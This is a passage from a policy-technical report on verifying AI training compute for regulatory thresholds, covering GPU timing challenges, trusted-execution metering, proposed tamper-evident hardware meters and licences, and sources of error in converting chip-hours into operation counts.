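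The fourth problem tests memory. The verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that requires scattered reads across that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the reads must cross a slower connection.

As expected, hash searches on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia GPU, took longer while a 1.1-billion-parameter language model was running, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. On an H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle.

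The memory test gave the clearest result. On a machine with an H100, responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the 60 gigabytes of test data were in the host's memory than when they were on the GPU. A 72-billion-parameter model didn't fit on the GPU alongside the test data and pushed some of it out, which visibly delayed the response.

Monfared and colleagues measured the overheads while a language model ran continuously for ten minutes. The three computing problems increased power use and took up GPU memory. The hash search and the squarings noticeably slowed the model. The memory test had little effect on power or speed, but it reserved 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. An operator can't spare that much on a chip that is training a large model, so the test would be more useful for chips that the operator says are idle.

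The evidence for any regulatory use is still weak. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for deciding that a chip is busy and report no rates of false alarms or missed activity. They call the measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. The competing jobs were language models answering prompts, so the experiments don't show how well the challenges would detect a training run across thousands of GPUs. A late answer shows only that something else was using the chip at that moment, not how many operations the chip performed in total.

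The method also allows one GPU to respond to a challenge in place of another of the same model. In the memory test, each H100 could stand in for only one other, because it has room for only one 60-gigabyte block. An operator would therefore need 1,000 idle chips to hide 1,000 busy ones. If the verifier had a complete list of chips and challenged them all at once, the operator would have no spare chips to use.

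### Signing existing readings inside the host

The nearest practical way to produce a signed usage record is to run a small metering program in a trusted execution environment on the host's CPU. The program would read the GPU's figures at fixed intervals, add the time, a sequence number and the verifier's random value, and sign the result. The CPU's attestation would show which program held the signing key. An administrator then could not replace the program unnoticed or edit a record after it was signed. S-FaaS and AccTEE already meter CPU programs in a similar way.

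The reading itself is the weak point because, in the GPU's ordinary mode, the driver that supplies the figures runs outside the trusted environment, where an administrator can replace it. If a false driver reported tensor activity of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the metering program would sign 0.1. Monfared and colleagues likewise conclude that a trusted environment on the host can issue challenges and log the responses, but cannot ensure that an untrusted GPU behaves correctly.

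Putting the GPU in confidential mode solves this part of the problem. The driver then runs inside the protected virtual machine and encrypts and authenticates its communication with the GPU, so the host's administrator can't substitute false values. But the tensor readings are no longer available in this mode, and the virtual machine belongs to the customer, who may be the developer under examination. The verifier would have to approve the machine's core software, including the driver and the metering program, and use attestation to confirm that the customer was running the approved version. Because developers change their training code often, it is probably most practical to approve a fixed base and run the training code on it without administrator rights.

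The metering program could still measure time. In this mode the GPU serves one virtual machine, and its session keys are destroyed when the machine shuts down or the GPU resets. If the program responds to a fresh random value from the verifier at 09:00 and another at 17:00 in the same session, the GPU was attached to that machine for the eight hours between. This would be a signed record of allocated chip-hours, tied to a genuine chip and known firmware. It is better evidence than the provider's log, but a chip that sat idle for those eight hours would produce the same record.

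The arrangement also doesn't cover time the chip spends outside confidential mode. If the operator restarts the chip in its ordinary mode overnight, the metering program records nothing, and the verifier has to assume the chip ran at full speed until morning.

Computing overhead may not be a serious obstacle. One protected virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 copies of the metering program. NVIDIA found that confidential mode barely reduced throughput on its Blackwell Ultra servers when a model was answering requests. Training across many servers could slow down more because it exchanges more data between them.

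Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial trusted execution environments, in some cases at low cost. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that Nvidia's confidential mode does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more for a regulator than for an ordinary cloud customer, because the operator has the hardware in its own building and may have a reason to cheat.

### What a regulator could request now

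A regulator could get signed usage records with little new technology when an honest provider rents chips to an independent developer. The provider would sign its allocation logs and, where it has access to the data, each chip's average tensor activity. Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic regulation with cooperative providers, which is roughly this situation. The regulator could use the records to catch a developer that understated its use of that provider. They would be much less useful if the provider was willing to help the developer, or if the provider and the developer were the same company.

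A company that controls its own data center could still send signed readings every day to the regulator or an outside service. It could falsify them, but it would have to do so continuously and keep the false figures consistent with its power use and its list of chips. Daily reporting would therefore be better at deterring a company from adjusting its total after the fact than at deterring one that had planned from the start to evade the threshold.

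The signed count of chip-hours from confidential mode is the best record that existing parts can provide if an operator would tamper with software but not attack the hardware. No record from current chips is reliable if the operator has the skill and motive to attack them physically.

For a smaller company, chip-hours can be enough to show that a model stayed below a compute threshold. Suppose the verifier knows that a company had 4,000 H100s in total and used them for 60 days. At their peak rate, those chips could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice as many in 8-bit. No model trained from scratch on them in that time could have crossed California's threshold.

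Over 90 days, 20,000 H100s could perform at most 1.5 × 10^26 16-bit operations. At 40% utilization they would perform about 6 × 10^25, well below the threshold. A company that truthfully reported this lower figure could not confirm it with chip-hours alone, and its own administrators control the counters that could support it.

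## Proposed hardware meters that the operator cannot alter

To support an operation count from its own data center, a company needs a counter that its administrators cannot change. O'Gara and colleagues call this a secure meter. They contrast it with the performance counters already in AI chips, which users can directly control and reset. Users could not alter a secure meter's values, and nobody could reset it except on an agreed occasion, such as the renewal of a licence to use the chip. They want it to count arithmetic operations, total instructions, use of the tensor cores, data moved to and from memory, and data sent off the chip. Counting several quantities makes cheating harder, because an operator who falsified one figure would have to keep the others consistent with it.

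The count also has to survive a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues would keep it in a monotonic counter, a component whose value can only rise. Flash memory, which holds data without power, is too slow to record every operation and would soon wear out. They suggest keeping the live count in fast memory, copying it to flash about once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough charge for a final copy when the power fails. Without that final copy, a chip working at the rate in the sample record could lose up to 1.4 × 10^18 operations from its count at each power cut. Alternatively, the chip could round its total up every time it starts, so that any error makes the count too high. This would suit a verifier checking that a developer stayed below a threshold, though it would also slightly overstate honest operators' usage at every restart.

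### Hardening the existing counters

Ansari distinguishes three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest adapts the counters that chips already have, which an administrator can currently reset or pause.

In a hardened version, the counters would work as they do now, but firmware signed by the chipmaker would block any command to clear or pause them. A small processor on the same chip would read them at intervals, add each reading to a stored total and pass the total to the component that holds the signing key, which would produce a signed usage record. The path from the counters to that component would need as much protection as the counters themselves.

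Some of the parts needed for such a meter already exist. In *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. Some of these run the GPU's system software and have full access to its memory controllers. Readings that stay on the chip are harder to falsify than readings that pass through a driver on the host.

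This design could be added to chips already in use if new firmware were enough. But a chip accepts only firmware signed by its maker, so no regulator or outside laboratory could install the meter without the maker's help. Nvidia would also have to make the counters available to the signing component in confidential mode, which currently turns them off. Ansari considers this design the weakest of the three against a determined adversary and recommends a sealed design for international verification.

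### FlexHEG: a separate processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the metering in a small, separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator. A secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. The processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can publish the plans for outsiders to audit.

Petrie and Aarne favor a version in which the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path by which data enters or leaves the accelerator. They suggest building it into the network card, because another company could make a replacement card without redesigning the accelerator. For a training run on many accelerators, the count would work as follows:

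1. Each accelerator switches off and on again, which clears its stored data. Its interlock starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The interlock adds the accelerator's operations to the session's count as it works.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its full log, which lists every session that contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
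5. When results leave the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate containing the log.

Separate entries for each accelerator prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, a small amount compared with the gigabytes accelerators exchange during training.

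The running total in the sample record covers all the work a chip has done, for any user. A FlexHEG log covers only the work that could have contributed to a particular output, such as a model's weights, which is closer to the compute that the threshold laws count. The log can still miss work whose results the accelerator never transmitted, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training data.

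Data from outside the cluster needs a separate check because it may contain the results of earlier training. The interlock would record a hash of this data, and an auditor could later confirm where the data came from. Another option is to admit only data whose hash an auditor first saw some months earlier. If each run were capped at 10^26 operations and outside data had to wait three months, a developer would need more than two years to chain enough runs to reach 10^27 operations.

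The second step is the weakest part of the procedure because Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can determine how many operations its accelerator has performed. They suggest that it could get the figure from performance counters, from the programs sent to the chip or from power use, all of which have weaknesses. An interlock outside the chip can observe the data going in and out but not the arithmetic. To check the arithmetic, the guarantee processor could recompute a random sample of results to check for any that the declared operations could not have produced. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip for this task.

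The enclosure contains sensors that detect an attempt to open it, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. A tamper-responding enclosure then deletes the secret keys or permanently disables the accelerator. Manufacturers have made such enclosures for decades, but for smaller devices that produce less heat. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

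An enclosure for AI chips must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and allow for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. An enclosure around a whole server or rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain a part that needs replacing.

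Ansari thinks one enclosure would be easier to harden than protections scattered across a chip, but it would be a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data went through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne give a partial estimate, which is that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, its fast connection to other GPUs, would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power.

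### Embedded blocks with a usage allowance

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data one way or the other. Each block also stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on.

To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorizer, possibly a regulator. The authorizer signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then increases the allowance by a set amount. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits, and when it reaches zero the block stops its part of the chip. A fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation, so anyone trying to use the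 chip without a licence would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them.

The blocks would take up little space. Checking signatures requires about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for a complete block. Ten thousand blocks would need 4 × 10^8 transistors, about 0.5% of the 8 × 10^10 on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add the defenses found in smartcards and payment terminals. But blocks four times as large would still take up only 2% of the chip, so area is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Fitting thousands of blocks into the physical layout may be harder, and Petrie acknowledges that the work would need substantial support from leading chip designers.

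Petrie designed the blocks to stop unauthorized use, and in their main form they cannot produce a signed usage record. Each block holds only the authorizer's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. This makes the design more secure, because the chip contains no secret key to copy. As future work, Petrie suggests a log in which the blocks attest to the computations they have permitted. The chip would need its own secret key to sign such a log, so the design would lose part of that security advantage.

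Even without records from the chips, the authorizer would know how much allowance it had issued. If licences for a company's chips permitted at most 5 × 10^25 operations in total, those chips could not have performed more, whatever the company reported. This upper limit could help confirm a company's claim that it stayed below a threshold. The verifier would first have to convert the allowance into arithmetic operations, because a block that routes data counts routing steps.

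### Metering and licensing

A meter only reports usage, while an allowance limits it and can stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into licences, meters and throttling actions, which slow or stop the chip when a licence runs out. A licensing system so defined needs a meter, but a meter can work without licences or throttling. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes signed compute licences for AI agents and requires the compute budget to be in a unit that hardware can measure, such as operations or running time.

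Two other proposals give each chip an allowance. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie describes firmware that reads a signed licence for a set number of clock cycles, subtracts cycles as the chip runs and halts the chip when none are left. Clock cycles are a proxy for operations, but Petrie chose them because they are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of operations, and that a chip shut down or slow severely once it reaches its quota.

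| Proposal | What it counts | Signed usage reports | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened counters (Ansari) | Operations, instructions and data traffic | Possible with a protected signing key | Only if combined with licences |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | Operations that could have contributed to an output | Yes | Optional |
| Embedded blocks (Petrie) | Uses of the circuitry each block controls | No, but a possible addition | Yes |
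| Firmware licensing (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*) | Clock cycles | Not required | Yes |
| Operation quotas (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Operations | Not required | Yes, or slow it severely |

A meter is enough for the threshold laws in force, because they do not forbid training large models. A legal cap on training, such as the one proposed in New York, would be a stronger reason to use allowances, though a state could also enforce a cap with meters and fines.

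An allowance could still give the operator a reason to hand over its records. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, suggests operating licences for cases where a chip's user refuses a legally required check. A regulator could renew each licence only after receiving complete records for the previous period, so an operator that withheld them would eventually lose the use of its chips.

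The drawback is that a faulty allowance can halt a legitimate training run, whereas a faulty meter produces a wrong figure that someone can correct later. The authorizer's keys also become a target, since a thief could issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy of the keys would leave the chips permanently unusable. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence and making licences last for days, so that a network failure would not stop the chips at once.

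Allowances are much harder to accept politically. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets a foreign authority disable their chips. Chipmakers may object too, as Nvidia has publicly stressed that its products contain no kill switches. A regulator that needs only usage figures would do better to ask for a meter without a kill switch.

### How much tampering a meter must withstand

O'Gara and colleagues define three terms for how well a device withstands tampering, based on what an attacker can afford. Tamper-proof measures make tampering impossible for any relevant attacker. Tamper-resistant measures put it beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply, but do not prevent it. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof in a scheme that covers only start-ups but tamper-resistant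 in one that covers governments.

CNAS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, they spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to remain undetected, and in an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. Ansari sorts adversaries by resources into commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states.

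For threshold reporting, the main adversary is a company subject to the law. Petrie and Aarne treat such companies as covert adversaries, which may cheat if they think they won't be caught. Anyone involved might report the scheme, so the company would probably confine the work to a few trusted employees. But a larger scheme is still possible. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

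CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that phones and game systems already use hardware to block unapproved software, but that manufacturers do not usually design these protections to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the device.

### The argument for tamper evidence

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking claims about past use, as long as nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. A verifier that finds tampering can reject the records and investigate. A limit on future use needs stronger protection, because the operator may already have finished the forbidden run by the time an inspector arrives. Ansari also supports tamper evidence as the standard and compares it to nuclear safeguards, which rely on inspectors finding evidence of violations rather than on making violations physically impossible.

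Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the chips, but a small sample can be enough. Suppose a developer spread 1.2 × 10^26 operations evenly over 10,000 chips and wants its records to total less than 10^26. It has to hide a sixth of the work, so it must tamper with about 1,700 chips even if each of them reports nothing. An inspector who examines 30 chips at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. But if the true total were 1.01 × 10^26, tampering with 100 chips would be enough, and a 30-chip sample would miss all of them about three times in four. Inspectors would need larger samples for totals near the threshold, and they could not simply excuse chips that the operator reported as lost.

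Petrie and Aarne suggest that some of the evidence could come from the seals and continuous video already used to monitor nuclear materials, and data centers usually have cameras. They recommend combining several methods because some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone who tampers with a chip might copy its private key and use it to report false information. The false records would have valid signatures, and software elsewhere could produce them without running the chip. If an inspector later found marks of tampering on the chip, they might not show when the key was copied, so the verifier would have to doubt every record since the last clean inspection.

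If each chip has its own key, someone who copies a key can falsify only that chip's records. To hide a sixth of the work in the example above, the developer would have to copy about 1,700 keys and leave physical marks on as many chips. A key shared by many chips would be far more dangerous, as would a software flaw that exposed keys without leaving such marks.

The case for tamper evidence therefore still holds despite this objection, but the signing key needs stronger protection than the rest of the meter. One option is an enclosure that deletes the key when someone opens it. Another is to derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that the chip cannot recreate the key if the enclosure is damaged. Having the chip generate its own key also avoids leaving a copy at the factory.

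When the party being checked is a state, tamper evidence also depends on trust in the factory. A state that influenced a chip's design or manufacture could weaken every meter before the chips were sold, and inspectors comparing one chip with another would see no difference. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways to check that chips match their approved designs and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Factory tampering is a serious problem for treaties, but less so for a regulator checking a company that buys the same chips as everyone else.

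### Readiness, cost and the chips already in use

As of late 2026, no working AI accelerator with a secure operation meter appears to exist. In an April survey, Ansari classes on-chip metering among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise states that full governance functions built into chips are not yet available for most hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power.

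Work on enclosures may be further along. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated blog post, names Tamper Sec and Earendil as developers of tamper protection for AI hardware. It adds that little public information is available about how secure their products are.

Ansari cites CNAS's 2024 report for the estimate that development would take 18 months to four years. Adding the four years for such chips to spread brings the total to five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the process would end between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The estimate covers on-chip governance in general, and a simple meter might take less time.

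Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different method. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. Adding equipment to existing servers could be faster, taking two to four years if integration goes well, but operators might be able to disconnect it more easily than circuitry inside the chip. Their four component projects, which go well beyond metering, would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, a modest engineering effort for the chip industry. Persuading chipmakers and data-center operators to adopt the result is probably harder.

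Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support. On a $5 billion data center, 5% is $250 million. O'Gara and colleagues expect any added cost to be a small percentage of the price of a leading chip, but sealed enclosures would make maintenance slower and more expensive.

False alarms could be a bigger burden than the hardware. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. If the enclosures were tamper-evident, each alarm might require a visit from an inspector. If they disabled the chip instead, the operator would lose an expensive accelerator each time, and training might be interrupted. This is another reason to prefer tamper-evident enclosures where the law requires only a report.

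Manufacturers still sell chips without secure meters. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. If this growth continued and every new chip had a meter from a certain date, chips without meters would provide about 19% of that computing power after two years and less than 4% after four.

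By then the older chips would matter little for frontier training, but the legal thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could still pass the EU threshold in about a month. Unless legislators raise the thresholds, regulators will need some other way to account for the older chips for as long as they keep working.

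## Chip-hours, operation counts and the error in each

The hours a chip ran can be recorded even if it has no secure meter. A regulator would have to convert those hours into operations, the unit used in the threshold laws, before adding them to direct counts from newer chips. The conversion introduces an error, which for some models could be larger than the difference between their training compute and the threshold.

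### Four totals for one training run

A usage record could measure compute in any of four units. Allocated chip-hours count the time that a provider assigned chips to a customer. Active chip-hours exclude time when the chips ran no program. Operations executed count every arithmetic step the chips performed. Operations needed count only the steps that the training calculation mathematically requires, excluding repeated work.

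Suppose a developer trains a language model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 25 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The developer rents 35,000 H100s for 90 days, and the chips are idle for 7% of that time. While active, they work at 40% of their peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic and repeat some calculations to save memory.

An H100's peak rate is about 989 × 10^12 operations per second in ordinary, or "dense", 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that rate, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours.

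| Unit | Total for the run | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated chip-hours | 75.6 million | The provider's allocation log |
| Active chip-hours | 70.3 million | Monitoring software |
| Operations executed | 1.0 × 10^26 | A meter on the chip, or an estimate from utilization |
| Operations needed | 7.5 × 10^25 | The developer's figures for the model and its data |

All four totals are correct, but counting executed operations puts the model right at California's threshold, while counting needed operations puts it a quarter below.

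A verifier that knew only the active chip-hours would have to assume that the chips always ran at their peak rate. Its upper bound would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, or 2.5 times the number executed. If it knew only the allocated chip-hours, its upper bound would be 2.7 × 10^26.

### The two standard estimates

The usual estimate of the operations needed is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model makes a prediction in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many because it calculates corrections for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer, as *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or 7.5 × 10^25 in total for the model above.

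The other, hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the peak rate per chip and the utilization. Over the full 90 days, including idle time, the chips in the example average 37% of their peak rate, which gives 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

The result depends on what "utilization" means. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, distinguishes hardware FLOP utilization, which includes every operation the chips execute, from model FLOP utilization, which includes only the operations in the six-times formula. In the example, these are 40% and 30% during active time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an outsider can measure the hardware figure more easily, because the model figure depends on how many tokens the developer processed. A careless developer could also enter the NVML utilization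 reading, which measures only the share of time a program was running. That reading would be about 93% here and would give an estimate of 2.5 × 10^26.

The European Commission (2025) accepts both approaches in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because a provider may have to make the estimate before training ends. It expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

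The margin is wide enough that a reported figure can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A provider can report 8 × 10^24 operations and meet the accuracy standard even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side. A meter accurate to within a few percent would be much more precise than the Commission currently requires.

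A poor guess about utilization can put an estimate outside even this margin. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization to convert 370,000 H100-hours into 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Under the same assumption, a provider would convert the 70.3 million active chip-hours above into 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The 7.5 × 10^25 operations needed are 40% below that figure, which is outside the margin.

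*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts typical model FLOP utilization for language models at 20% to 60%. It recommends the hardware approach for regulation because utilization is usually less sensitive information than the details of a model and its data. Estimates from the two approaches can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses.

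Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a more than tenfold difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This limit is too loose to be of much use, because a developer could understate its compute ninefold and stay within it. They also suggest combining the estimates with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower value. If the estimates were 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, but the ordinary average would be above it. Finding out why the estimates differ would be better than averaging them.

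### Number formats and sparsity

Chips can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The Commission nevertheless counts all operations equally. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, does the same in its *Issue Brief*, on the grounds that the number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities.

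A verifier with only a record of chip-hours can't tell which number format the developer used, so it has to double its upper bound on the operation count unless it can rule out 8-bit arithmetic.

Chipmakers also advertise a higher peak rate for sparse arithmetic. In Nvidia's version, half the parameters in each small group are zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that involve them. The advertised rate is twice the dense rate because it counts the skipped operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters. Under that rule, the dense peak is the correct limit, and a verifier that used the sparse rate would set its bound twice as high as necessary.

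| Assumed peak rate | Operations per H100-hour | Upper bound for 70 million chip-hours | Chip-hours that could reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 28 million |
| 8-bit, dense | 7.1 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^26 | 14 million |
| 8-bit, advertised sparse rate | 1.4 × 10^19 | 10^27 | 7 million |

If the chips actually performed 10^26 operations, the bound in the last row is ten times too high.

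For chips that work in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest one, which may overestimate the total. They also suggest that the factor of six in the standard formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a model design with one-bit parameters. They derive that number from energy use, which is far lower for a one-bit operation than for a 16-bit one. But their own rule is to count operations in all formats equally, which doesn't support the reduction.

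A meter's designers also have to decide what counts as one operation. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts this as one operation, whereas chip specifications usually count it as two. A meter that counted it as one would report 5 × 10^25 operations for the run above, half the correct number, and the signature would still be valid. The signed record should therefore state which convention it uses.

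### Recomputation

During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate results called activations, which it needs for the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and recalculate them later.

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a method in which the chips run the forward pass a second time just before the backward pass. This raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight. The chips therefore execute a third more operations than the model requires, which accounts for the difference between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 in the example.

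Selective recomputation adds fewer operations because it repeats only part of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. The percentage it adds grows with the length of the text. For a model with a width of 16,384, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, the formulas in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* give an increase of about 3% for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 19% for texts of 131,072 tokens.

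In the earlier example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the chips executed 1.5 times the declared 10^25 operations. One extra forward pass would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25. Something else, such as failed work or a second round of recomputation, would have to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24. The report warns that an operator could use such a gap to hide illicit computation. A verifier who knows the recomputation method can at least calculate how large the gap should be.

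An honest developer may not know how much its chips recomputed. *Know What You Need* (2026) points out that training software sometimes combines the backward pass with similar memory-saving methods without any explicit statement.

The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of their estimates. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends leaving it out, because recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says developers should instead count all the compute a project uses, and describes the Forum as representing industry interests.

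The Forum's reasoning for leaving out recomputation is sound if the count is meant to predict capability, since two identical models would otherwise have different totals because one developer had less memory. But a chip's meter counts repeated operations along with the rest, so a total that included them would be easier to verify. If they are excluded, someone has to subtract them from the reading, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to overstate the amount recomputed.

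Under the Commission's rule, a provider could still report the uncorrected reading in many cases. With one full extra forward pass, the true figure is 25% below the reading, which is within the 30% margin. With the 1.5-to-1 ratio in the MIRI example, it is 33% below, just outside the margin.

### Errors in the six-times formula

The formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For the model with a width of 16,384, the omitted operations add about 8% to the estimate at 8,192 tokens and about 133% at 131,072 tokens. Software that skips unnecessary comparisons between tokens can reduce both additions. *NSP* (2026) shows the effect in a sample batch of training data, where a few long texts took most of the operations even though short texts supplied most of the tokens.

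Erben and colleagues found a much smaller error for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. About 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. The formula would be less reliable if much of the training used long texts.

The Commission recommends the formula only for some large, dense models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The Commission counts a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Practically every current language model passes this test, since one twelfth of a million tokens is only about 83,000. The test should probably use the model's width instead of its parameter count, because width determines how much attention adds to the total.

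Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. Erben and colleagues would therefore count only the active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters and 40 billion are active for each token, counting all 600 billion would make the estimate 15 times too high.

### Restarts, idle time and mixed chips

When a chip fails during training, the developer usually restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model. The chips then repeat any work done since that copy was saved, so the meter counts it twice.

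The error can be small even when failures are frequent. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours reduced model FLOP utilization in Llama 3's training by only 1%. But the loss depends on how often the developer saves the model. If Meta had saved it once an hour, it would have lost an average of half an hour of work to each of the 466 interruptions recorded over 54 days of that run, for a total of 18% of that period.

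Idle time adds almost nothing to an operation count, but an allocation log would count idle hours as if the chips were working. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work as sources of idle compute, and gives 7% as an illustrative idle share for a whole company. The resulting error is much smaller than the one from not knowing utilization, and ordinary activity readings could correct most of it.

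Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log the chip-hours of every workload and publish a breakdown every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. The 6% applies to how a company divides its compute among activities, and converting chip-hours into operations would add further error.

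Most large companies own several types of chip. The Commission's hardware formula uses an average peak rate, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilization, but otherwise the total can be wrong. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization and 10,000 A100s at 50%. With the Commission's rounded peak of 300 × 10^12 for an A100, the averaged formula overstates the total by about 6%. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids this error.

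Another option is to convert all chip-hours into H100-equivalents. At peak 16-bit rates, an A100-hour is worth about 0.3 H100-hours. But A100s can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so an A100-hour is worth only about 0.15 H100-hours when the H100 uses that format. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. A signed record should also keep the original hours for each chip type, so that a verifier can redo the conversion.

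### Estimating operations from power

Power readings could narrow the wide bound from chip-hours alone, especially for older chips without a secure meter. *FLOP Around and Find Out LLM Training Workload Size* describes a test on two V100s, an older Nvidia data-center GPU. The experimenter ran 88 small training workloads with known operation counts and read the chips' power draw twice a second. The experimenter used two thirds of the workloads to calibrate an estimator and the rest to test it.

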